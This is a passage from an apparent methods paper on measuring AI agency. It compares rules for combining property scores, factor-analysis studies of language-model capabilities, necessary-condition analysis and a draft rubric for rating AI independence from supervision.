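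A weighted mean always lies between a system's lowest and highest scores. The coding agent's scores range from 0.6 to 0.8, so it qualifies under any weights if the cut-off is 0.6 or lower. The thermostat and the script each have scores ranging from 0 to 1, so either can get any mean in that range, depending on the weights.

The order of two systems holds under every weighting only when one scores at least as high as the other on every property, which is also Dung's condition for having higher agency. If the lower-ranked system is ahead on even one property, an evaluator can reverse the order by giving that property enough weight. Only two of the six pairs meet the condition: the coding agent is above the chat model, and the script is never below the thermostat. The script can overtake even the coding agent if independence gets more than half of the total weight and the other four properties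 share the rest equally.

Under the three-of-five rule, a system qualifies as an agent exactly when its third-highest score reaches the cut-off. That score is 0.2 for the thermostat, 0.4 for the script, 0.5 for the chat model and 0.8 for the coding agent. At a cut-off of 0.2, all four systems are agents. The script no longer qualifies once the cut-off rises above 0.4, nor does the chat model once it rises above 0.5. Even at a cut-off of 0.4, a rater who gave the script 0.3 for memory would exclude it.

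Requiring each of the first three properties gives steadier results. At any cut-off above 0.2 and up to 0.6, only the coding agent qualifies. Above 0.6, no system qualifies, because the coding agent has to ask for approval before risky steps. At a cut-off of 0.7, a system would stop counting as an agent when its developer added a safety check, which seems a poor reason to exclude it.

A stable verdict can still be wrong. The coding agent passes easily because it scores well on all five properties, but Barandiaran and colleagues would deny that it is an agent because its goals are not its own. None of the five scores measures whether a system's goals are its own, so changing the weights could not reveal the disagreement.

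### How much must two agents have in common?

If the rule requires any *m* properties from a list of *n*, two systems that qualify can be very different, but they must share at least 2*m* − *n* properties. Together they have at least 2*m* properties, counting shared ones twice, and the list contains only *n*. If *m* is no more than half of *n*, they may share none.

If a system needs at least three of five properties to qualify, any two qualifying systems must share at least one, and the script and the chat model share only one. Three qualifying systems may have no property common to all of them. For example, if the properties are A to E, systems with ABC, CDE and ABD all qualify, and any two of them overlap, but no property belongs to all three. This is the strict form of Wittgenstein's family resemblance.

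Psychiatrists diagnose borderline personality disorder with a rule of this kind. *Heterogeneity of borderline personality disorder symptoms in help-seeking adolescents* explains that the American *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* lists nine criteria, of which a patient must meet at least five. This allows 256 qualifying combinations. Two patients with the same diagnosis may share only one criterion if each meets exactly five.

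This variety may cause practical problems. According to *Cluster analysis of personality traits in psychiatric patients with borderline personality disorder*, treatments work for suicidal, self-harming and impulsive behaviour but are less effective for depressive symptoms, and the mixture of patients under one label may partly explain why it is hard to help them all. A regulator who used a count to define AI agents could have a similar problem. Restricting file access would limit the nightly script but make no difference to a chat model without it.

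*Cluster analysis* also reports that attempts to divide the patients into subtypes have produced different numbers of groups with different characteristics. The list of criteria may be part of the difficulty. *Underlying Dimensions of Borderline Personality Disorder*, a review of statistical studies, notes that the nine criteria mix personality traits, behaviours and symptoms. Lists for agency are similarly mixed, because planning is an ability of the system while independence depends largely on what its owner permits.

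However, the number of possible combinations makes the problem look worse than it is. For a patient who meets exactly five criteria, only five of the other 125 five-criterion combinations share just one criterion with that patient's combination. If all these combinations were equally common, two such patients would share 2.8 criteria on average. In practice they are not equally common, because some criteria occur much more often than others.

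*Borderline personality disorder diagnosis in a new key* goes further and suggests that the differences between common combinations hardly matter. It describes each criterion by ratings on a newer system of personality traits, then averages the ratings for the five, seven, eight and nine most frequent criteria. Agreement among the four average profiles was 0.98, where 1 is complete agreement. But each set contains the one before it, so the profiles were bound to be similar. The comparison does not test whether two patients who share only one criterion resemble each other.

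The threshold of five is also open to question. *The self-reference effect as a behavioral indicator of identity disturbances* cites criticism that such diagnostic thresholds are poorly justified. Raising the threshold to six would reduce the qualifying combinations from 256 to 130, and any two patients would share at least three criteria. Lowering it to four would allow 382 combinations, and two patients might share none of the criteria. Anyone who defines agency by a count of properties can use the same arithmetic to decide how much variety to accept.

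### From the average to the minimum

The mean, the geometric mean and the minimum belong to one family of formulas. Fares Fourati uses this family in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* to show how much the scores of language models depend on compensation. The generalised mean is

*M*ₚ = ((*x*₁ᵖ + *x*₂ᵖ + … + *x*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

The power mean with exponent *p* is the ordinary mean when *p* is 1. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the minimum as *p* falls without limit. Evaluators can therefore vary how much a high score on one property compensates for a low score on another, instead of choosing between two extremes.

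Fourati applied the formula to the ten domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published for GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025.

| Model | Mean (*p* = 1) | *p* = 0.5 | Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | *p* = −1 | Average over *p* from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

He recommends the last column as a summary because it does not depend on a single value of *p*. It still depends on the range of values, which he chose because values below it reduce almost every uneven profile to zero and values above it hide serious deficits. He also points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning test, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because a test score depends on how hard the questions are.

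The 16% score depends on the number used to replace zeros. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, so its true geometric mean is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with one-millionth, which produces the 16%. Replacing them with one-hundredth would give GPT-5 about 39%, and with one-billionth about 8%.

A geometric mean also depends on how finely evaluators divide the properties. GPT-5 scored 70% on Hendrycks and colleagues' reasoning domain, despite scoring zero on one of its five parts, adapting to changed rules. When Fourati took a weighted geometric mean of the parts, the reasoning score fell to 19%. A system has more chances to score zero on a longer list, so an evaluator who splits planning into ten skills may conclude that no system can plan.

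Hendrycks and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties because they reserve the name AGI for a score of 100%. Each of the ten domains contributes at most 10%, so full marks in every domain are a necessary condition for AGI. A strong domain can make up for a weak one in scores below 100%, but this does not change the verdict. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* accordingly concludes that the systems in Hendrycks and colleagues' study do not qualify as AGI, because the definition requires parity with an educated adult across the whole profile.

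### Concepts in political science

Political scientists face the same choice with concepts such as democracy and the welfare state. In *Social Science Concepts and Measurement*, Gary Goertz treats the combination rule as part of a concept's structure and asks how far the properties can substitute for one another. If a researcher defines democracy by necessary conditions, the matching rule is to take the lowest score among the properties, or something close to it. An average would let a free press make up for rigged elections, which the definition rules out. Family-resemblance concepts permit substitution, so a count or an average suits them better.

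*The many roads to Rome*, a paper on family-resemblance concepts in social science, observes that each sufficient combination of properties in a definition like Longworth and Scarantino's either-or list can serve as a subtype, with no extra properties needed to tell the subtypes apart. This partly addresses the variety that a count allows. An evaluator could report which combination qualified the script and which qualified the chat model, instead of reporting only that both are agents. A regulator could then write separate rules for systems that qualify by planning and those that qualify by acting unsupervised.

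### Democracy as half average and half product

V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, uses a compromise. Its electoral democracy index combines five components, each scored from 0 to 1: elected officials (*E*), clean elections (*C*), freedom of association (*A*), suffrage (*S*), and freedom of expression (*F*), which includes access to alternative sources of information. The formula in its 2025 codebook is

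index = ½ (*E* × *C* × *A* × *S* × *F*) + ½ (*E*/8 + *C*/4 + *A*/4 + *S*/8 + *F*/4).

The first half lowers the score of a country that is weak on any component, following the "weakest link" argument. The second half allows what the codebook calls partial "compensation", where strength in one component partly makes up for weakness in another. The first approach makes sense because a wide suffrage means little if officials invent the results. The second makes sense because a government that stops censoring newspapers has made some progress even if it has not yet held an election. V-Dem (2026) still builds the index from these two parts and lists them separately, so researchers who reject the compromise can use either one.

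The compromise can produce odd comparisons. Suppose an invented country has full marks on everything except suffrage, where it scores zero. Its product is 0 and its weighted mean is 0.875, so its index is 0.44. A second country scores 0.7 on all five components. Its product is 0.17 and its index is 0.43, slightly below that of the country where nobody can vote. Real countries are unlikely to have such an extreme profile, but AI systems often do, since engineers can leave out an ability entirely.

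V-Dem multiplies the scores without taking a root, which is why the second country's product is so far below 0.7. A product tends to be lower the more components it has, so an evaluator who copied this method for agency could not compare a total based on five properties with one based on ten. With equal weights for the five invented scores, V-Dem's formula gives the coding agent 0.48, the script 0.25, the chat model 0.19 and the thermostat 0.15. The script again scores higher than the chat model, although the script cannot plan.

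### The Human Development Index and its critics

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person. Until 2010 the index was the ordinary mean of the three. The UNDP then switched to the geometric mean because the old formula treated the three as perfect substitutes, as VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* explains.

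In *The First Law of Development Stats* (2010), a blog post for New York University's Development Research Institute, Bill Easterly and Laura Freschi argued that the new formula made Africa look worse than it should. Francisco Rodríguez replied for the UNDP in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010) that the effect on any region was beside the point, and that critics should ask whether the method made sense. He was right that an unwelcome result does not refute a formula. But the UNDP had chosen the formula, so it was reasonable to ask how much of Africa's position came from that choice and how much from the data.

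NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) held the data constant and changed only the formula. The switch substantially lowered the scores of countries already near the bottom, a disproportionate number of which were in sub-Saharan Africa. Evaluators of AI systems could run the same check whenever they revise a scoring rule, to separate the effect of the new rule from changes in the systems.

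The economist Martin Ravallion (2012) argued in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* that the new index had greatly reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries compared with rich ones, and that most users would not realise this. The formula nominally gives all three components the same weight, but in a geometric mean the value of a small improvement in one component also depends on the other scores.

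Suppose a poor country scores 0.6 for longevity, 0.3 for schooling and 0.2 for income. Its geometric mean is 0.33. A small gain in longevity adds about 0.18 times its size to the index, whereas under the ordinary mean it would add a third of its size. In a rich country with 0.9 on all three, the same gain still adds a third. An equal improvement in lifespan therefore raises the poor country's index by little more than half as much as the rich country's.

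The same thing happens with agency. The chat model scores 0.1 for its effect on the environment and 0.6 for planning. Under a geometric mean, a small improvement in the first raises the agency score six times as much as an equal improvement in the second. A developer would therefore add a tool to raise the score or remove one to lower it, even though the evaluator had announced equal weights. That may be the right incentive, but the evaluator should choose it knowingly.

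The choice of rule affected rankings less than the dispute might suggest. *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index* compares the 2010 index with alternatives Ravallion had proposed and finds that they rank countries in largely the same order. Countries where people live longer tend to have more schooling and higher incomes too, so most countries rank similarly under any sensible rule. The invented scores for the four test cases do not have this pattern. The two most independent systems cannot plan, and the chat model plans better than it does anything else. If real AI systems are this uneven, the combination rule will matter much more for agency than for human development.

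## Can factor analysis find the properties and their weights?

Evaluators who average several scores must choose which properties to include and how to weight them. They can base the weights on judgement or on studies of human intelligence, but the same system may count as an agent under some weights and not under others. Psychologists often make such decisions with factor analysis, a statistical method that starts from the correlations among scores. If people who score high on one test tend to score high on the others, the tests may all depend on something that nobody has measured directly.

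Factor analysis works for agency only if the indicators relate to agency in a particular way and researchers have scores for a suitable range of systems.

### From correlations to weights

A factor is an unobserved variable that researchers infer from the correlations among indicators. In the simplest case there is one factor, *f*, and a system's score on indicator *i* is

*x*ᵢ = *L*ᵢ*f* + *e*ᵢ.

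The loading, *L*ᵢ, measures how strongly the indicator depends on the factor. The error, *e*ᵢ, covers everything that affects only this indicator, such as an oddly worded question or a careless rater. Researchers usually rescale the scores so that each indicator has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The loading is then the correlation between the indicator and the factor, and its square is the share of the indicator's variance that the factor explains.

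If the errors are unrelated to the factor and to each other, two indicators correlate only because both depend on the factor, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. For example, hypothetical loadings of 0.8 for planning, 0.7 for persistence, 0.6 for goal pursuit and 0.5 for independence imply the following correlations.

| | Planning | Persistence | Goal pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
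| Persistence | 0.56 | | |
| Goal pursuit | 0.48 | 0.42 | |
| Independence | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

In practice, researchers know the correlations and work backwards to the loadings. To find planning's squared loading, they multiply its correlations with persistence and goal pursuit, then divide by the correlation between those two: 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. If they use independence in place of goal pursuit, they get 0.56 × 0.40 / 0.35, which is also 0.64. We would expect this agreement if a single factor explains the correlations. With real data, the estimates never agree perfectly, so software looks for the loadings that come closest to reproducing the whole table of correlations.

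Researchers can then estimate where each system lies on the factor. The best weight for an indicator is proportional to its loading divided by its error variance, *L*ᵢ/(1 − *L*ᵢ²).

| Indicator | Loading | Error variance | Weight before scaling | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.8 | 0.36 | 2.22 | 43% |
| Persistence | 0.7 | 0.51 | 1.37 | 26% |
| Goal pursuit | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 18% |
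| Independence | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 13% |

Planning gets more than three times as much weight as independence, but the unequal weights improve the score only slightly. The weighted score has a correlation of 0.89 with the factor, compared with 0.87 for a simple average of the four indicators. An evaluator therefore loses very little by using equal weights if one factor explains the correlations among the indicators. If one factor does not explain them, the formula provides no reason to prefer its weights.

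### How many factors, and which ones?

Parallel analysis is a common way to choose the number of factors. Researchers combine the indicators into a weighted total that captures as much of the variation as possible, then find a second combination that does the same for the variation that remains, and so on. In the example, the first combination captures as much variation as 2.27 indicators, and the second only 0.72. The researchers repeat the calculation on random data of the same size, where each combination captures about as much variation as one indicator. They keep one factor for each combination that captures more variation than its random counterpart, which gives one factor here.

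*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) cites research in which the procedure gave the wrong number of factors in about a quarter of cases.

When there are several factors, the correlations between tests do not determine what each factor represents. Suppose researchers give AI systems several tests of planning and several of independence. In one solution, every test has a loading of 0.7 on a general factor, and a second factor separates the two groups, with loadings of 0.4 for planning and −0.4 for independence. Researchers can rotate these factors to get another solution that fits the correlations equally well. The planning tests then load 0.78 on one factor and 0.21 on the other, while the independence tests do the reverse.

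Both solutions imply a correlation of 0.65 between tests of the same kind and 0.33 between tests of different kinds. From the same data, one researcher could therefore report a general factor of agency and another could report two separate properties. Researchers usually prefer a rotation in which each test loads mainly on one factor, because it is easier to interpret.

The analysis so far is exploratory, which means the software can give any indicator a loading on any factor. In a confirmatory analysis, researchers fix some loadings at zero in advance (Kearns, 2025, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). For example, they might predict that the independence tests don't load on the planning factor. Confirmatory analysis is a stricter test of a theory because the prediction can fail.

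Researchers judge a model's fit by comparing the correlations it implies with those they observed. If goal pursuit and independence correlated at 0.50, the one-factor example would be wrong by 0.20 for that pair, perhaps because both scores depend on the same permission. Three indices are common:

- SRMR summarises the differences between the observed and implied correlations.
- RMSEA also measures misfit, but allows for how many quantities the researchers estimated.
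- CFI measures the improvement over a model in which the indicators are unrelated.

By the conventions Kearns uses, a fit is acceptable if CFI is at least 0.90 and the other two are no higher than 0.10. It is excellent if CFI is at least 0.95 and the others are no higher than 0.06. Even an excellent fit shows only that a model can reproduce the correlations, and a different model might reproduce them equally well.

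### Does agency cause its indicators?

The equation for *x*ᵢ treats each indicator as an effect of the factor, which statisticians call a reflective model. In a formative model, the indicators are parts of the construct, while in a network model they cause each other. For instance, a system that plans well may persist longer because it has other routes to try, and persisting may give it more information to plan with.

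| Model | What causes what | Do the indicators have to correlate? | If engineers improve planning alone | Matching form of definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective | Agency causes the indicators | Yes | Agency and the other indicators stay the same | One underlying attribute, with the indicators as evidence |
| Formative | The indicators make up agency | No | Agency may rise, but the other indicators need not | A list of required conditions, or a count |
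| Network | The indicators cause each other | Yes, if they are linked | Linked indicators change too | A cluster of properties that support each other |

A reflective model fits the idea that all agents share some hidden attribute. The attribute may be necessary for agency, but no single indicator is, because each is only evidence of the attribute and can be misleading. A formative model fits both a list of necessary conditions and a counting rule, which differ only in how they combine the indicators. A network model fits a homeostatic property cluster whose properties sustain one another. If a separate mechanism, such as training, produced all the properties instead, the correlations would look more like those of a reflective model.

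Factor analysis gives suitable weights only under a reflective model. The invented scores for the four test cases show what can go wrong otherwise. The thermostat and the nightly script have full independence and no planning, while the chat model plans fairly well but has little independence. Across the four systems, the correlation between planning and independence is −0.80. Four cases are far too few for a factor analysis, but if a larger sample had the same pattern, a factor with a positive loading for planning would probably have a negative loading for independence. An evaluator who used those loadings as weights would lower a system's agency score for working alone.

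On a formative reading, the negative correlation is not a problem. Planning and independence can both be parts of agency even if engineers rarely build them into the same system, just as people can hold wealth in either savings or property. The weights then have to come from the definition or from the purpose of the score. A regulator, for example, could choose the weights that best predict how often a system causes harm.

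Researchers cannot tell from correlations which model is right, because a network can produce the same table of correlations as a single factor. But if they train a system to plan better and its persistence improves too, that is evidence for a network, provided the training did not also affect persistence directly.

Persistence after a failure could plausibly be an effect of some underlying capacity, but independence depends partly on which steps a company requires a person to approve, and no capacity inside the system causes that decision. A single reflective model, which treats every indicator as an effect of the same underlying capacity, would therefore misrepresent at least one of the properties that most frameworks list.

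### Why a necessary condition can be invisible

Factor analysis relies on differences between systems. If every system in a sample has a property to the same degree, the property has no variance, so it cannot correlate with other properties or have a loading. Suppose researchers score 100 AI agents that can all act on their environment. If they record this ability only as present or absent, their analysis will give it no weight, even if nothing could be an agent without it.

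Factor analysis can also miss a necessary condition that varies a little. Suppose that scores on some property are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that a system's success on long tasks can be anything from 0 up to its score on the property. The property is necessary for success, since a system must score at least 0.6 on it to reach a success level of 0.6. But it is not sufficient, because a system with a perfect score can still fail.

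Across the full range of scores, the property's correlation with success is about 0.65, similar to that of an ordinary indicator. Among systems that score above 0.9 on the property, the correlation drops to about 0.05. Researchers who studied only those systems would probably discard the property, although it is still necessary.

Jan Dul, a management researcher, developed Necessary Condition Analysis to look for such conditions directly. Researchers plot the outcome against the property and check whether the upper left corner is empty. A system in that corner would have a high outcome with little of the property. They then draw a line along the upper edge of the data and divide the empty area above it by the total area in which points could lie. In the example, the line is the diagonal of a square, so the result is 0.5. To test whether chance could have left the corner empty, they shuffle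 the outcomes among the systems many times and repeat the calculation each time.

The line also shows how much of the property each level of the outcome requires, which helps set a minimum. But a single system in the corner can move the line, so one rating error can hide a necessary condition. The method also needs some systems in the sample that lack the property, because otherwise there is no corner to inspect.

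Evaluators of agency also need to measure the outcome separately from the property. If the outcome is a total agency score that includes planning, systems with no planning will tend to have low totals by construction. Using success on long tasks as the outcome would avoid this problem, but the analysis would then identify what success requires, not what "agent" means. If every system that completes week-long tasks contains a language model, a language model will count as necessary, even though a robot with some other design could still be an agent.

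### Three factors or one?

Researchers have applied factor analysis to the abilities of language models since at least 2023. Four such studies analyse only test performance, not ratings of agency, autonomy or behavioural tendencies, so we cannot use their factors and loadings to identify which properties make up agency. The studies do show how the method performs on AI systems.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. The three factors explained 82% of the variance, but the fit was poor, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26. A second analysis, using a Bayesian method that works better with small samples, grouped the tasks in much the same way.

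Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on language modelling (−0.50). A single general ability could not easily explain both correlations, which supports separating the factors.

Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests. They predicted four abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, but their confirmatory model failed because it produced negative error variances, which are impossible. They then explored the data and settled on a general factor that affects all 12 tests, plus a narrower one for knowledge and reading. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40–50% in studies of people.

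Their final model has a CFI of 0.984 and an SRMR of 0.025, but its RMSEA of 0.089 exceeds their preset limit of 0.08. They also allowed the errors of three pairs of tests to correlate, in one case because the software suggested it. Because they adjusted the model to fit these data, its good fit to the same data only weakly confirms it. They obtained similar results from two larger selections of models, but those came from the same collection.

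The largest share of variance explained by a single factor is 75%, in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), which analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks. The loadings ranged from 0.77 to 0.94. The paper reports no fit indices, so it is hard to tell whether one factor is enough.

| Study | Models | Tests | Factors | Variance explained by the largest factor |
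|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 narrower | 65.6% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% |

The studies used different tests, statistical methods and models, so their results don't show that three abilities merged into one between 2023 and 2026. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models a set of visual pattern puzzles, and scores on these had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. If the factor analysis had included more tests of that kind, it might well have found a second factor.

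Naming the factors is also a matter of judgement. In the HellaSwag test, for example, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Burnell and colleagues classified it in advance as a test of knowledge, but it loaded on the factor they called comprehension. Ilić and Gignac classified it as a test of reasoning.

Two benchmarks in the 2026 analysis test models as agents. Terminal-Bench, which sets command-line tasks, has a loading of 0.83 on the factor, and τ-bench, which tests conversational agents, has one of 0.82. The factor might therefore seem usable as a measure of agency.

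But if we apply the weighting formula to the published loadings, GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, gets about 21% of the total weight, while the two agent benchmarks together get about 13%. The score would depend more on answering science questions than on acting. That may be reasonable for a measure of general ability, but a chat model without tools could score well while changing nothing outside the conversation.

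### Is the general factor just model size?

A factor can reflect a common cause of the indicators rather than the construct researchers are looking for. Suppose planning and persistence each correlate at 0.7 with an AI model's size, and nothing else connects them. They will then correlate with each other at 0.49. If several other indicators depend on size in the same way, a one-factor model will fit perfectly with size as the factor.

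Model size correlates with the factors in these studies. Size is usually measured by the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, or by the logarithm of that number. In Burnell and colleagues' study, the logarithm correlates at 0.70 with the comprehension factor and at about 0.5 with each of the other two factors. Ilić and Gignac report a correlation of 0.54 between the number of parameters and their general factor.

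Kearns tested how much of the correlation between tasks comes from model size, using 4,395 models and 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles and language tasks. After he statistically removed the effect of size, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the correlation, but much of it remains.

He then fitted a standard model with five factors, one of which accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained. Size predicted about 47% of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns concluded that the factor was largely a proxy for size, and built a second model that included size as an influence on the factors. The second model also stretched out scores near the level of guessing and near 100%, where equal gains in ability produce smaller gains in score. Its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and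 14%.

His comparison suggests that the second change, stretching the scores, caused most of the difference. When he stretched the scores but left size out, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with both changes. The dominant factor may therefore have come largely from treating percentages as if they rose steadily with ability. Evaluators who rate agency on scales with a top and a bottom could create a false factor in the same way.

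Adding size also had mixed effects on fit. With stretched scores, it improved two indices that weigh accuracy against complexity, but it slightly worsened RMSEA, from 0.062 to 0.068, and CFI, from 0.984 to 0.978.

Kearns also tested whether his factors could predict scores on a task he had left out. He used the lowest 80% of scores on that task to predict the highest 20%, and repeated this for all 19 tasks. The average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method and 3.56 for size alone. But the improvement over the existing method was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from one task.

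Even if size explained a factor completely, researchers should not necessarily remove the effect of size. Larger models may plan better because they are larger, in which case removing that effect would remove part of the ability. Controlling for size makes more sense when researchers want to know whether two abilities are connected for reasons other than size.

For agency, the kind of product may be a bigger problem than size. A company that sells an "agent" may add tools, memory and wide permissions together, while a company that sells a chat product adds none of them. These properties would correlate strongly across products, and a factor analysis would find a factor that might represent only the decision to sell one kind of product or the other. Researchers could check this by comparing versions of the same product with different combinations of tools and permissions.

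### Small samples and related models

Correlations estimated from few systems are imprecise. Burnell and colleagues estimated the correlation between their comprehension and reasoning factors at 0.51, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.73, so the two abilities might be almost separate or closely connected. They also had to estimate more than 100 loadings and error variances from only 29 models.

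Adding models helps less than it appears to, because many are related. Of the 29 models, 17 came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere. Public collections contain thousands of models, but many are slightly altered copies of others. Ilić and Gignac reduced 3,862 models to 591 by removing first those with nearly the same scores, then those with similar names and the same number of parameters. Some of the remaining models may still be related, because versions of the same original can have different names.

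Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several members of one household. They correct for it by dividing the number of people by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the size of each group and *r* measures how alike its members are. If 600 models came in families of 20 and *r* were 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 57 unrelated models. The formula applies to estimates of an average, so it is only a rough guide to how much precision correlations lose.

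How researchers choose the systems matters as much as how many they include. Kearns doubts that language models form a population in the usual sense, since companies may release only those that did well in internal tests, and new models quickly replace old ones. Databases of agents also filter what they include. All 30 products in the 2025 AI Agent Index had to meet minimum requirements for autonomy and goal complexity, which narrows the range of both properties and may weaken their correlations with other properties. A factor analysis of agency would need to include systems that barely qualify as agents and some that do not qualify at all, such as the nightly script.

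### Differences between systems and the workings of one system

A factor summarises how systems differ from each other, and it may not correspond to anything inside a particular system. For example, typists who type faster than others may also make fewer mistakes, because they have had more practice, but when one typist speeds up, they usually make more mistakes.

The same could happen with AI agents. Agent products with more tools may also work more independently, because both features are typical of expensive products for companies. But if a company adds a payment tool to one of its agents, the company may start to require approval for more steps. In that case, someone who predicted the tool's effect from the correlation between products would expect the agent to become more independent, when it would become less so.

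For the same reason, the reasoning factor in the 2023 study is not evidence that any of the 29 models has a separate part that does the reasoning. Researchers would have to intervene on a model's internals to find out. Kearns recommends this as a next step because his data cannot show that the factors cause the test scores.

### A scale for human agency

Researchers have used factor analysis to build a scale for agency in people. *Constructing General Human Agency Indicators (GHAIs) and a General Personal Agency Scale* (D'Italia and Okulicz-Kozaryn, 2024) defines human agency as a person's capacity to control their life and pursue goals they set for themselves. The study used a national survey of Americans in middle and later life, with 4,032 respondents in one wave and 2,732 in a later one.

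They decided what to look for before they calculated any correlations. They drew up a framework from earlier research that separates the freedom to pursue goals from success in achieving them, and what people do by themselves from what they do through or with others. They then found 30 survey questions about control, self-determination, influence or ability that matched or resembled questions from earlier studies of agency.

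Repeated exploratory analyses narrowed the set to 9 to 13 questions with a strong and consistent pattern of loadings. Confirmatory analysis then supported two scales of nine questions each. One measures personal agency, and the other combines six of the same questions with three about achieving goals. In both scales, a general factor affects all the questions and narrower factors affect some of them.

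The framework includes agency through and with other people, but neither scale measures it. This omission may be acceptable under a reflective model, where each question is only evidence of an underlying attribute and can be replaced by other questions. But if acting through and with others is part of what agency is, as the framework suggests, the scales leave out part of the construct.

An evaluator who used this procedure for AI systems could easily remove independence in the same way. Companies set permissions for commercial and legal reasons, so independence might correlate only weakly with planning and persistence. The evaluator would then have a statistical reason to drop it. The remaining items would form a more consistent scale, but it would no longer measure whether a system can act without approval.

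The evaluator also could not reuse the human questions as they are. These questions ask people how free they feel to decide how to lead their lives, and a language model can answer confidently whatever its tools and permissions are. The definition also requires self-set goals, which would exclude the coding agent before anyone had scored it.

Even the name of a factor can mislead. D'Italia and Okulicz-Kozaryn note that personality researchers already use "agency" for a trait that combines extraversion with openness to experience. They argue that a person can set and pursue goals without any of that trait's characteristics. If talkative, inventive chat models loaded highly on a factor, it might resemble agency in the personality researchers' sense, but that would not make the models better at pursuing goals.

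## How is a scoring rubric written, and do raters agree on it?

Factor analysis starts from a table of scores, so someone first has to decide what to score and how. Because no instrument can measure how independent an AI system is or how well it plans, a rater looks at the evidence and chooses a level from a rubric. Another rater may choose a different level.

### From a definition to a list of properties

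Evaluators first state the construct and its boundaries. To measure independence from supervision, which is one side of autonomy, they might define it as the extent to which a system affects things outside the conversation without a person approving or watching what it does. This definition leaves out who chose the goal and how well the system does the work. Evaluators also need to specify the product version, its tools and its permissions.

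A rubric for agency as a whole needs several properties, and evaluators can collect candidates from rival theories. They might take continuous operation from Franklin and Graesser's definition, adaptation to changed consequences from Kenton and colleagues', and having goals of one's own from Barandiaran and colleagues'. Evaluators may reject some of these later, but that is easier than noticing a property missing from the list.

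Experts then judge how well the list covers the construct. In a method the psychologist Charles Lawshe proposed in 1975, each expert marks each item as essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. If 8 of 10 experts call planning essential, its score is (8 − 5)/5 = 0.6, and a score of 0 means exactly half did. The experts should also identify anything missing from the list. They should hold different theories of agency, since people who share a theory are likely to overlook the same things.

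Benchmarks can have large gaps in what they cover. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities that matter under the EU AI Act. Hallucination accounted for 61.6% of the relevant coverage and reliable performance for 31.2%. No question covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Raters can't learn about those abilities from the answers to these questions, however carefully they score them.

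### Four levels of independence from supervision

Each level needs a test that raters can apply to what they observe. If a level is described only as "highly independent", each rater has to decide what that means. The following draft has four levels. "Outside actions" affect anything beyond the conversation, and "risky actions" are deleting data, spending money, installing software and publishing.

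| Level | Test | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person approves or carries out every outside action | Settings or logs that show approval before each action |
| 1 | The system takes some outside actions without approval, but waits for approval before at least one kind of risky action | Logs that show actions of both kinds |
| 2 | No action needs approval, but a person watches the work and can stop it | Settings without an approval step, and a record of who was watching |
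| 3 | No action needs approval, and nobody watches the work | Logs of ten complete runs, and confirmation that nobody had the job of watching |

Of the four test cases, the chat model is at level 0 because a person has to carry out anything it suggests. The coding agent is at level 1. The thermostat and the nightly script are at level 3, which is correct because the rubric for this property does not measure intelligence or planning. Raters may mark the thermostat down because it seems too simple for the top level, so their training should include a case like it.

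Trying the draft rubric on a dozen varied systems would reveal problems. For example, an agent that needs approval only for one rare payment gets the same level as one that stops for approval every few minutes. The draft also rates a system that needs approval as less independent than one that someone watches, which is debatable when the approver clicks "yes" without reading. After revising a level, evaluators should rescore the systems they rated under the old wording.

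A rubric also has to state which evidence takes priority when sources conflict. For example, a company may advertise an agent as fully autonomous although its default settings require approval. One sensible order is logs, then settings, then technical documents, then advertisements. If there is no evidence, the rater should enter "unknown" rather than zero, because a zero would make poorly documented products look less independent than they are.

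### How much do raters agree beyond chance?

Suppose two raters independently sort 50 systems into agents and non-agents.

| | Rater B: agent | Rater B: not an agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: agent | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Rater A: not an agent | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 50 |

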